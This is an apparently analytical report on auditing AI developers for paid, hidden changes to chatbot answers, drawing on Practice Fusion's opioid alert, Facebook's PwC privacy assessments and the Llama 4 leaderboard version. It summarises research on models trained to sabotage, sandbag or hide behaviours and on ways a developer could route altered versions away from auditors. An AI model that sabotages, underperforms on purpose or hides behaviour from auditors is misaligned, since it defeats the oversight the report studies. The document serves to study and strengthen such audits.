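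(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A change that affects 1 prompt in 100 takes about 300 prompts to find, and a change that affects 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Sending 30,000 prompts is easy, but judging the answers would take a person 250 hours at 30 seconds each. A change this rare could still matter, because a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would show it in 10,000 of those answers.

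Actual audits can be much smaller than this. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) generated about 2,100 transcripts for *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using the same settings as Anthropic's own pre-release audits. If each transcript were one random prompt, 2,100 would give a 95% chance of seeing a change that affects 1 prompt in 700, but only a 19% chance of seeing one that affects 1 in 10,000.

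But an auditor who suspects a deal over German hotels can ask about German hotels instead of choosing prompts at random, and might see the effect within a few questions. The experiment by Treutlein and colleagues shows how well this can work. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent wrote test scenarios, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent alone identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It had produced incriminating transcripts for the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations.

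That audit had some advantages a hotel auditor would lack. The researcher knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide it, and the models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say such models should be hard to tell from benign ones without data from the relevant kind of use.

If the developer serves the changed version only to users whom the auditor cannot imitate, then *p* is zero for the auditor and no number of prompts will reveal the change. Some users are easy to imitate. In AuditBench, the agent only had to claim to work at Anthropic to get the special treatment. The agent discovered this in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another when it used the helper that gets the model to write users' messages. The hotel auditor could rent an internet connection in Germany. But the auditor cannot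 reach the changed version through prompts if the developer's routing software checks for a ministry's staff accounts, or if that version runs on a classified network.

### Methods that do not need the right prompt

Two recent methods may help when an auditor doesn't know which prompts trigger a behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it tends to pick it up with less training than one that lacks it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. In a separate test on Qwen3.6, a publicly available model, the method also detected a naturally occurring fault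 in which the model claimed to have run code when it had not.

The auditor would still have to guess roughly what to look for, such as biased travel advice, and have something to compare the model with. Kane and colleagues have not tested the method against alternatives in a realistic audit.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two differ. The auditor does not have to guess the exact trigger, because related prompts can also produce a difference. A question about Austrian hotels, for example, might give the auditor a first hint of the German deal.

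Both methods look for traces of training in the weights. Neither would help much if the developer had carried out the deal with a system prompt or a filter, or had given the auditor different weights from those it served to German users.

### Recognising an answer that someone paid for

Even an auditor who sees the changed behaviour may not recognise it. It looks normal for a chatbot to name a large hotel chain first, so the auditor would have to compare many answers. Suppose the unaltered chatbot names the chain first 20% of the time and the altered one 30%. The auditor would need to ask each version about 300 hotel questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The auditor would also need access to an unaltered version.

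A real difference could still have an innocent cause, such as good reviews of the chain in the training data. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues has the same problem. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, it ranked politically sensitive prompts much higher than chance would. An auditor could tell from this that the model processes those topics unusually, but not whether an official had requested this, the developer was being cautious, or the training data were already censored.

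Harmless oddities can also mislead auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors received five models and had to identify which were deliberately underperforming on tests. The organisers had also given models distracting habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having wrongly flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two underperformers. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for tossing a coin.

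Taylor and colleagues asked one team to fool the other, so this is close to a worst case. But ordinary chatbots have many odd habits even when no one is trying to confuse an auditor, and few of those habits are likely to come from a deal. Similarly, testing Practice Fusion's medical software would not have shown that a drug company had paid for its opioid alert.

### When the tested version is not the released one

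In the cases so far, the auditor has at least tested a version that the developer serves to someone. In April 2025, the public leaderboard LMArena ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released for developers to download. LMArena ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers. Meta's launch post, which the blogger Willison quoted in *Llama 4*, cited a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

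LMArena objected in a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced. It said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that these comparisons showed longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version did much worse, ranking below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

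heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's reply that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The article adds that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". This was a partial disclosure, but people could easily assume that the score applied to the model they were downloading. LMArena said it would update its policies to prevent such confusion.

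There's no sign that an outside party asked for this customisation, and Meta had its own reasons to want it. But a developer could hide a side agreement the same way, by giving the auditor its ordinary version and its customers the altered one. LMArena could resolve the matter fairly quickly because Meta had published the weights, which allowed LMArena to test the released version itself. Outsiders can't obtain a copy of a closed model such as ChatGPT to make that comparison.

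### Tying the tested version to the deployed one

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at their second level of assurance to check that the model under test matches the one in public use. The simplest evidence would be a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the hash. An auditor could calculate the hash of the weights it tested and compare it with the hash of the weights on the developer's servers.

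The auditor should supervise both hash calculations, since a developer willing to serve a different version could also report a false hash. The comparison also has to include the system prompt, filters and routing rules, because adding a sentence about hotels to the prompt would not change the weights or their hash.

Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust the developer. Some processors can record which software they have loaded and sign that record with a secret key that the machine's operator cannot easily extract. An auditor could then check remotely that a server was running the audited version. However, the check covers only the servers the auditor knows about, and the developer might send German users to other servers. Setting this up across a large company's data centres would also take a lot of work.

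Comparing outputs requires less cooperation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the tested version and the public service and looks for differences. This would probably have exposed the Llama 4 switch within a few dozen prompts, because the two versions' writing styles were so different. But chatbot outputs are partly random, so two copies of the same version often give different answers. To find a rare change, the auditor would again need about 3/*p* prompts, and more if the difference was subtle.

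The developer's logs may be the best evidence about versions the auditor can't reach. An auditor could rerun a random sample of logged requests, including those from ministry staff and German users, on the version it had tested. If the new answers differed from the logged ones by more than chance would explain, some users had probably received a different version. Because the requests came from real users, the auditor would not need to imitate them. It could also sample each large customer separately, so that it did not miss one customer's version among millions of ordinary requests.

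Using the logs raises privacy problems because they contain people's conversations. To reduce these problems, the auditor could work on the developer's premises or use software that shows it only the mismatches. The logs may also be incomplete. Checking their totals against customers' bills and the developer's computing records would make it harder to leave out all of a customer's logs.

All of this evidence goes out of date when the developer changes something, so the auditor would need to repeat the checks, preferably without warning. The developer could also keep a dated record of the hash of every version it serves and give the auditor copies, so that the developer could not rewrite the record later.

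Even a perfect match between the tested model and the deployed one would not rule out a deal. If the developer had built the hotel preference into the version everyone uses, the auditor would have tested the right model and might still have missed it. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a gradual rollout, but it gives the auditor a specific version to ask about and a reason to ask who requested it. To check the answer, the auditor would need the developer's commercial records or a counterparty willing to talk.

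## Practice Fusion: a drug company pays to shape certified medical software

Federal prosecutors obtained commercial records of this kind from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made medical-records software for doctors. Practice Fusion gave the software away and made money partly by charging drug companies for alerts, messages that appear on a doctor's screen during a visit and suggest a question, a test or a note for the file. In 2016 it built an alert for an opioid maker that wanted doctors to prescribe more of its painkillers.

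Practice Fusion admitted this in the *Statement of Facts* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, 2020), part of an agreement to defer the company's prosecution. The opioid maker appears there as "Pharma Co. X". As in the hotel example, an outside party paid to change advice that users probably took to be neutral. But this deal really happened, the advice concerned addictive drugs, and an outside body had certified the software.

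### Three alerts and a menu

The drug company sold extended-release opioids, which act over many hours. They are more dangerous than immediate-release opioids, and they earned the company more. By 2015 doctors had become wary of them, and the company told Practice Fusion that the average dose of its leading product was falling.

Practice Fusion responded with a sequence of three alerts. The first encouraged doctors to record a patient's pain from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third told the doctor to make a treatment plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

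The doctor filled in the plan by choosing from a menu of nine options, listed alphabetically. The options included physical therapy, surgery, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The menu did not name any brand or recommend one option over another.

The equal treatment departed from medical advice. In March 2016, about four months before the alert went live, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. The CDC advised doctors to prefer treatments other than opioids, to start with immediate-release opioids if they used any, and to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert. The menu still listed extended-release opioids for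 patients who had never taken an opioid, patients whose pain was only four out of ten, and patients who had only had two separate bouts of acute pain. The label on the drug company's leading product also reserved it for patients for whom other treatments would not work.

Marketing staff helped with the design. In January 2016, the drug company's director of online marketing asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping the box would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Within a week, a Practice Fusion sales director sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.

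The drug company later asked for a menu based on a list of treatments in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, with opioids added. The article had called the benefits of opioids for chronic pain questionable and recommended screening patients for addiction. The companies used the list but left out the precautions. In 2013, they had discussed an alert to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue it.

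The drug company's product category took up only a few bracketed words in the finished menu, a change as small as adding one sentence to a system prompt.

### What the drug company paid and expected

The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. The drug company agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, or $959,700 in total. The money came from its marketing department.

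A year earlier, the Practice Fusion sales director had estimated that the drug company would get 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue in return. At the price the companies eventually agreed on, each dollar spent would have brought in roughly $9 to $12 of sales.

The alert ran from July 6, 2016, until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. By the end of November 2016, it had appeared to 97,000 healthcare providers during 21 million visits.

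### Whether doctors prescribed more opioids

It is unclear how many extra prescriptions the alert caused, if any. The Statement of Facts says in a heading that the alert led to additional prescriptions of the company's drugs. The text below says only that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and it gives no figures.

One would expect a higher rate even if the alert had no effect. The second and third alerts appeared only for patients in pain, so a doctor who treated many such patients would see more alerts and also prescribe more painkillers. Practice Fusion told the drug company in December 2016 that doctors had generally shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch. This comparison over time is somewhat better evidence, but other things could also have changed in those months. Practice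 Fusion could have settled the question by switching the alert on for a random half of its users and comparing the two halves.

The effect may also have been too small to notice in any one doctor's office. If the projection of 2,777 patients had been right, the alert would have produced one new patient about every 83,000 times it appeared. An auditor who watched it appear a thousand times would probably have seen nothing odd.

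The federal Anti-Kickback Statute prohibits a company from knowingly taking payment for recommending goods that a federal health programme may pay for. Practice Fusion broke that law by taking the money for this purpose, so prosecutors did not need to show that the alert had affected what doctors did. A rule for AI developers could similarly require them to report that someone had paid for a change, without anyone having to measure how much the answers had changed. The statute would not cover the hotel deal, because federal health programmes do not pay for hotel rooms.

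### What a reader of the contract would have learned

Practice Fusion's contract with the drug company named the company as the "funding source" and gave the price. But it also stated that the project would follow evidence-based national guidelines and would "not encourage the prescribing or utilization" of the company's own products, and it had a recognised measure of good pain care attached. An auditor who asked for the contract could reasonably have concluded that a drug company was sponsoring a project to improve the treatment of pain.

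Both companies understood that the purpose was to sell more extended-release opioids. The clause may still have been true on a narrow reading, since the menu did not name the drug company's products. But the drug company had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could expect to gain from almost any increase in demand for them.

The contract did contain a clue. It called for sending messages about the alert to doctors who prescribed immediate-release opioids or common anti-inflammatory painkillers. The drug company hoped to move these doctors' patients to its own products. A reader who knew the opioid business might have noticed the clue, but a software auditor probably would not have.

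Practice Fusion's staff deliberately kept the commercial case out of the sales documents. In April 2015 the sales director wrote, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal", and said the team would take the client through it instead. A senior colleague liked the final slides because they were short enough for the presenters to explain the commercial impact aloud. He also wrote that the aim was to sell the project as a study while getting commercial money to fund it. The companies included a study in the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After one meeting, an employee reported that the drug company's product managers did not care about the study and that for them "this was all about marketing".

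A lawyer for the drug company tried to review the deal while it was running. In December 2016, she attended a presentation of the alert's results. She said the alert had not had a proper legal review within her company, and she considered pausing it. The drug company then asked Practice Fusion for the relevant materials. The sales director who had closed the deal gathered them, and they did not explain the commercial objective. The Statement of Facts does not give the outcome of the review, but the alert ran for more than two years afterward. An auditor who depends on the audited company for documents could easily receive materials with the same omission.

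So a disclosed contract can show who paid for a change and still hide why. If the hotel chain's contract described a project to improve travel advice in Germany and disclaimed any favouritism, it might reassure an auditor who read nothing else. The contract would still be worth reading, because the payer's name can be a good reason to look further, as it is when an opioid maker's name appears on a contract for a pain alert.

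In Practice Fusion's case, an auditor who looked further could have found the purpose in several places:

- The drug company's marketing budget paid for the alert, and its three opioid brands were to share the cost equally.
- Emails about the drafts showed which edits had come from marketing staff.
- Notes from the first design call defined success partly as more prescriptions of the company's drugs, though with the word "appropriately" in capitals.
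- In May 2016 an employee complained that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

An auditor of an AI developer could ask for the equivalents, especially the measure of success the customer and the developer agreed on. For example, a hotel chain that wanted better travel advice would have little reason to ask for a monthly count of its own bookings. Companies that expected such questions might put less in writing, so the auditor could also ask managers to sign a statement that no unwritten understanding existed. Insurance regulators adopted this remedy after the AIG and Gen Re scandal.

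### What the certifier checked

Practice Fusion's software had a certificate from a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Software makers did not have to take part, but doctors needed certified software to receive certain federal incentive payments. ONC authorises outside organisations to certify the software.

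The government accused Practice Fusion of deceiving its certifier about data export and medical vocabularies, not about the opioid alert. In *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that the company had falsely claimed that users could export a standard set of summaries for all their patients. The company later switched that feature off, so doctors had to contact it to get their data out. The software also allegedly lacked standard medical vocabularies that the programme required. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme but settled these claims without a finding of liability.

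A more careful certifier might have caught both problems and, once Practice Fusion had fixed them, still certified the software with the alert in it. The certification rules for alerts mostly concern what the software can do. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide to a later version of these rules, requires that alerts appear while someone is using the software and that only certain users can configure them. An alert that suggested the wrong drug could meet both requirements.

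The settlement announcement does not identify the certifier or who paid for the certification. If Practice Fusion did, the certifier had the usual incentive to keep its client happy. But even without that incentive, it would have had little reason to ask who had requested a line in a menu.

One requirement came closer to addressing the problem. For each alert, certified software had to let users see certain facts about its origin, which ONC calls source attributes. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists those that applied before ONC revised the rules that year: the research behind the alert, its developer, its release date and its funding source. The contract's statement that the drug company "shall be the funding source" uses the same term, which suggests that whoever drafted it had the requirement in mind.

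Neither the Statement of Facts nor the announcement describes what the opioid alert displayed in this field. If the field named the drug company, a curious doctor could have found out who had paid. The announcement does not list a blank or misleading field among the government's complaints about certification. This is only weak evidence that the field was accurate, since the investigators may not have looked. Like the contract, an accurate field would have named the payer without mentioning the marketing department or its edits.

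### The settlement and prior approval

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. This included a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and the forfeiture of nearly $1 million it had made from the opioid deal. The remaining $118.6 million or so settled civil claims, including allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts and about certification.

Penalties of this size should deter similar deals if companies think they might be caught. A company that stood to gain $1 million from a deal, and to lose $26 million if prosecutors discovered it, would come out ahead on average only if the chance of discovery was below about 4%. The civil claims would lower that threshold. However, a sales team that keeps the deal's purpose out of its proposals may well believe the chance of discovery is close to zero.

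The agreement also required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct, and the U.S. Attorney's Office linked to a website with more than 400 of them. Outsiders rarely see how a company negotiated a change to its product. But these documents became public only after the alert had run for almost three years.

Prior approval is the remedy most relevant to AI. Practice Fusion had to hire an independent oversight organisation, which must review and approve any sponsored alert before the company can use it, and so before it can affect a patient. The reviewer does not need to discover anyone's motive. A pain specialist who compared the 2016 menu with the CDC guideline could have rejected the menu without seeing any emails about sales.

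The review requirement has weaknesses too. The reviewer sees only the alerts that Practice Fusion identifies as sponsored, so the company could avoid review by disguising the payment as a fee for something else. Practice Fusion also hires the reviewer, which gives the reviewer some incentive to be lenient, though a company under an agreement with prosecutors has more to lose from getting a bad alert approved. The requirement also doesn't apply to Practice Fusion's competitors.

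An AI developer could adopt the same procedure for any change that a customer or sponsor paid for. The review would often be harder than a review of medical alerts, because there is no national guideline on which hotel in Munich a chatbot should name first. A simpler policy would be to reject any paid change to a recommendation unless the chatbot tells users about it. The developer would also need to record who requested each change, or it could not tell the reviewer which ones to examine.

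### The end of the funding-source rule

After the Practice Fusion case, ONC strengthened the rules on source attributes and later abolished them. The stronger rules came in HTI-1, a regulation ONC (2024) published on January 9, 2024. It kept funding source as an attribute and added others, such as whether an alert used data on patients' demographics or social circumstances. Software makers had until the end of 2024 to provide plain-language descriptions, either on the screen or through a link.

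HTI-1 also covered predictive tools, including those based on AI. Developers had to describe each tool's intended use and the data they had used to train and test it, in a summary often called a model card. That December, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

About a year later, on December 29, 2025, ONC proposed to remove them. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have dropped 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one on alerts. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued that the model cards and related requirements had not proved useful in medical care, and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The public sent in more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports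 that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criterion on alerts as it was.

ONC conceded many points in its final rule, published on October 28, 2026, which drops only 14 criteria. But the rule still removes every source-attribute requirement, both for predictive tools and for ordinary alerts based on medical evidence, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). When the change takes effect on December 28, 2026, certification will not require software to show who funded an alert.

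According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC's reasoning relied partly on software developers' reports of little engagement from most clinical users. These reports are plausible, since doctors are busy and the information could be several clicks away, but developers also had an interest in making them because the rule cost them money. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that the government expects the whole of HTI-5 to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs.

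Low readership is a weaker argument against the funding field than against long model cards, because the field takes one line to fill in and could do some good even if hardly anyone read it. If one in 10,000 of the 97,000 providers who had received the opioid alert by November 2016 had checked who funded it, about ten people would have known, and any of them could have told a journalist or a regulator. A public list of funders would have been even more useful, because a researcher could have searched it for drug companies without opening each alert.

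Developers may keep the field, as ONC does not require them to remove anything from their products. Customers can also ask for it in their contracts. Legal 500 advises healthcare providers to review their software agreements, since many of the capabilities ONC has dropped will now depend on contracts and market expectations. A large hospital group could probably get a supplier to name the sponsor of every alert, but a small practice using free software, as Practice Fusion's customers did, would have much less bargaining power.

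## Facebook and PwC: privacy assessments and data-sharing deals

Practice Fusion's certifier mostly checked what the software could do. Facebook's assessor had the broader job of examining how the company protected its users' data, including data that other companies received. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made Facebook obtain these assessments in 2012, after accusing it of misleading users. According to the FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their personal information while it still shared that information with outside developers.

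Facebook settled the case under an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed. The order also required Facebook to run a privacy program. According to the requirements quoted in a records request by the advocacy group EPIC (2018), Facebook had to put specific employees in charge of the program, identify foreseeable risks to users' information, and assess whether its safeguards were sufficient. An independent professional had to assess the program after six months and then every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC for the assessments, with the government's approval.

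### From management's assertions to an opinion

PwC started from Facebook's own description of its privacy program. Facebook's managers made assertions about what the program achieved and listed the controls, or routine procedures, that supported each one. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) counted nine assertions and 61 controls. PwC tested the controls, recorded the results and gave an overall opinion.

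Suppose Facebook had asserted that it shared data only with partners that would protect it, and had listed an employee's review of every partner's application as a control. If PwC had picked 50 applications and found a record of review for each, the control would have passed. But a partner that received data under a privately negotiated contract might never have filled in an application, in which case the sample could not have included it.

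The wording of PwC's opinion reflected this method. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes PwC as finding that the controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC was judging the program that Facebook had described, so if Facebook had left a risk off its list, the risk would have remained even if every control had worked perfectly.

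Auditors commonly start from management's assertions, because they need a claim to test and a company's own staff usually know its systems best. PwC also tested the controls instead of taking Facebook's word for them. However, people who saw only the favourable opinion could easily have overestimated how hard PwC had looked for problems that Facebook had not listed.

The 2017 opinion covered the two years to February 2017. According to *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021), Facebook acknowledged a year later that a personality quiz on its platform had accessed data on more than 80 million users, and that the data had gone to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, before the 2016 US election. This doesn't prove that PwC tested the controls badly, because a control can work as described and still be too weak.

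### Affiliates outside the scope

In 2015, FTC staff noticed a possible gap in PwC's privacy assessment of Facebook. Facebook had bought many companies over the previous two years, including the messaging service WhatsApp, and the staff wanted PwC to "verify in detail" how far the assessment had covered each one. They sent the question to Facebook, and PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, explaining that Facebook was "our client". PwC expected Facebook to pass the answer on to the FTC.

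PwC wrote that "any independently operated affiliates were not included" in its assessment, because the order required a privacy program for Facebook itself. It did test Facebook's controls where an affiliate used them or connected with Facebook's products. PwC also said that Facebook's reply to the FTC was consistent with PwC's understanding. The public copies of both letters are heavily redacted and do not name the excluded affiliates.

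The FTC asked a similar question about the 2017 assessment. By then Facebook had added a control for assessing the effect of acquisitions, and it confirmed that PwC had tested the control. In its own letter of only a few sentences, PwC said that Facebook's description matched the one in the assessment.

An assessor working for the FTC would probably have answered the FTC directly and in more detail. But PwC stated the limit when the FTC asked, and in 2015 it offered to discuss the scope of its work with FTC staff. PwC and Facebook both read the order as excluding the affiliates, so nobody had to hide them from PwC, and more careful testing of the 61 controls would not have covered them.

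An audit of an AI developer could have the same gap if the contract defines the audited company as only the parent and a subsidiary builds the custom models for governments.

### A finding the public did not see

Facebook also let phone makers retrieve users' data so that people could use Facebook's features without its app. Speed Matters' *Facebook shared user data with device-makers, raising new data privacy concerns*, which summarises a June 2018 *New York Times* investigation, reports that Facebook had at least 60 such partners, including Apple, Amazon and Samsung. Some could retrieve a user's religion, political leaning and relationship status.

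PwC tested two of these partnerships for its 2013 assessment, those with Microsoft and BlackBerry maker Research in Motion. It found "limited evidence" that Facebook had monitored or assessed whether the companies followed its data policies. It warned that without comprehensive monitoring, Facebook would find it harder to detect privacy settings that partners had implemented wrongly. Facebook quoted these findings in an October 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

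So PwC had picked a relevant test, obtained evidence and recorded a weakness. Its overall opinion was still favourable, and that was the part the public heard about. In April 2013, *Facebook: Audit finds privacy practices sufficient* (Ortutay, 2013) reported Facebook's announcement of the result. Facebook had given Ortutay's news agency, the Associated Press, a copy of PwC's letter with some passages removed as trade secrets.

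An assessor can give a favourable opinion despite finding a weak control, because the opinion covers the whole program. If the program had about 60 controls in 2013, as it did two years later, one weak control would have been less than 2% of the total. But some controls matter much more than others, and this one concerned data that had already left the company. Readers of the announcement had no way to know that PwC had found a weakness, let alone judge how serious it was.

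In the copies the FTC released in 2018, PwC restricts its 2013 report to Facebook's management and the FTC. The FTC therefore had access to the finding from April 2013, when Facebook (2013) sent it the assessment. It is unclear why the FTC took no public action at the time. Its staff may have thought the weakness was minor, or raised it privately with Facebook.

Users and most members of Congress did not know about PwC's finding. The copy of the assessment that the FTC released in June 2018 omitted it, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Truthdig's *Facebook Let Smartphone Companies Access Your Private Data*. The finding became public that November, more than five and a half years after PwC reported it. The secrecy mattered mainly because the FTC was the only outside body in a position to act, and nobody else knew enough to ask what it was doing. A senator who had read the finding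 in 2013 could have asked the FTC within weeks.

### Whether PwC saw the other deals

Companies other than the phone makers also had special access. In the *New York Times* that December, Dance, LaForgia and Confessore (2018) reported that data-sharing deals had benefited more than 150 companies, and that Facebook had effectively exempted some of the largest from its usual privacy rules. They had obtained hundreds of pages of Facebook's internal documents, with records from 2017. This suggests an assessor could have found at least some of the deals in Facebook's own files.

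It is not publicly known whether PwC read all of Facebook's data-sharing contracts. The 2013 assessment shows that PwC examined two partnerships, but there is no similar evidence for the rest, and the FTC heavily redacted the later reports before releasing them. Facebook may have withheld the other contracts, PwC may never have asked for them, or PwC may have described them in a passage that is still redacted. A duty to disclose would have helped only if Facebook had withheld them. If PwC had read the contracts and written about them, publishing more of its report would have helped more.

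Facebook argued that its partners were service providers, meaning contractors that handled data on its behalf, rather than ordinary third parties. It therefore did not think it needed users' separate consent to share data with them. Axios' *Inside Facebook's newest data privacy black eye* (2018) reports Facebook's argument that phone makers needed the data to "recreate Facebook-like experiences" on their devices, and notes that there was no evidence of misuse in this case. Facebook's argument is reasonable for a phone that only displays a user's Facebook page, much as a web browser does.

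The case for treating a company as a service provider is weaker if it keeps the data or uses it to improve its own products. The order that later replaced the 2012 one exempts a service provider from the rules on third parties only if it uses the data at Facebook's direction and for no other purpose. Whether a phone maker would have met that test depends on what it did with the data, and PwC had found little evidence that Facebook was checking.

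The label can also affect what an auditor receives. An auditor who asks for all agreements to share data with third parties may not get those the company files under "service providers", even if nobody intends to deceive. An AI developer could classify the hotel chain's version of a chatbot as ordinary customer support and leave it off a list of altered models. A better request would describe what the auditor wants to find, such as every contract under which some users get different answers, whatever the developer calls it.

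### Terms of the 2019 settlement

In July 2019, the US government accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, partly by misrepresenting what information outside companies could obtain. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations but agreed to pay $5 billion under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). Facebook also accepted a stricter FTC order, which took effect in April 2020 after a judge approved the settlement.

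PwC did not continue as assessor. In October 2019, FTC chairman Joe Simons wrote to a senator that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors "in this case and others" by declining to re-approve those whose earlier work was not rigorous enough. Communications Daily obtained the letter and, in *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019), used earlier documents to identify the assessor as PwC.

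A regulator's right to approve assessors therefore gives it real power, but PwC had already completed three assessments before the FTC replaced it. Facebook still chose the candidates. The FTC could reject an assessor it considered weak, but it had to recognise poor work before it could object. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". Regulators can instead choose auditors themselves or assign them at random, as in an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

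The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains much more detailed rules for the assessor:

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| VIII.A | Facebook selects the assessor, and an independent privacy committee of its board must approve the choice. The assessor must give the FTC any documents it requests, even confidential or legally privileged ones. |
| VIII.B | An FTC official can approve or reject the people who will carry out each assessment. |
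| VIII.D | The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence it examined and explain why that evidence is sufficient. |
| VIII.E | Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and must not mislead it about any of them. |
| VIII.F | Facebook must provide all relevant information except where it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. |
| VIII.G | The assessor may not base any finding primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook's managers. |
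| VIII.I | Facebook can remove the assessor only if a majority of the privacy committee agrees. |
| X.A.5 | The assessor must meet the committee at least once a quarter, partly without managers present. |

The Justice Department received the same right as the FTC to approve the assessor. Of these rules, Clause VIII.E is the most useful against side agreements because Facebook has to disclose material facts without being asked, even about deals the assessor has never heard of. However, Facebook's staff decide which facts are material, and someone who thinks of a partner as a service provider might honestly decide that its contract is immaterial. If Facebook withheld a contract and the FTC found out, the FTC could treat that as a breach of the order.

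Under Clause VIII.G, the assessor can no longer rely "primarily" on what managers say. An FTC fact sheet describes the clause less strictly, as requiring the assessor to "look under the hood" and not rely "solely" on managers' statements. The order still allows those statements as supporting evidence, which seems sensible, since an assessor may have little else to go on when a promise was oral.

The order also brought WhatsApp into the privacy program and the assessments by name, and required Facebook to assess the risks of sharing data with other companies it owned. Facebook also had to check that its service providers could protect users' data, so calling a partner a service provider would no longer put it wholly outside the assessor's work.

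No clause in this part of the order requires Facebook or the FTC to publish the assessments.

### Protiviti's first report

Facebook chose Protiviti, a consulting firm owned by the staffing company Robert Half (Insurance Journal, 2023), as its next assessor, and the FTC's staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021 and was 230 pages long. Protiviti (2021) addressed the report to Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, Michel Protti, and copied it to the board's privacy committee. Facebook then sent it to the FTC and the Justice Department.

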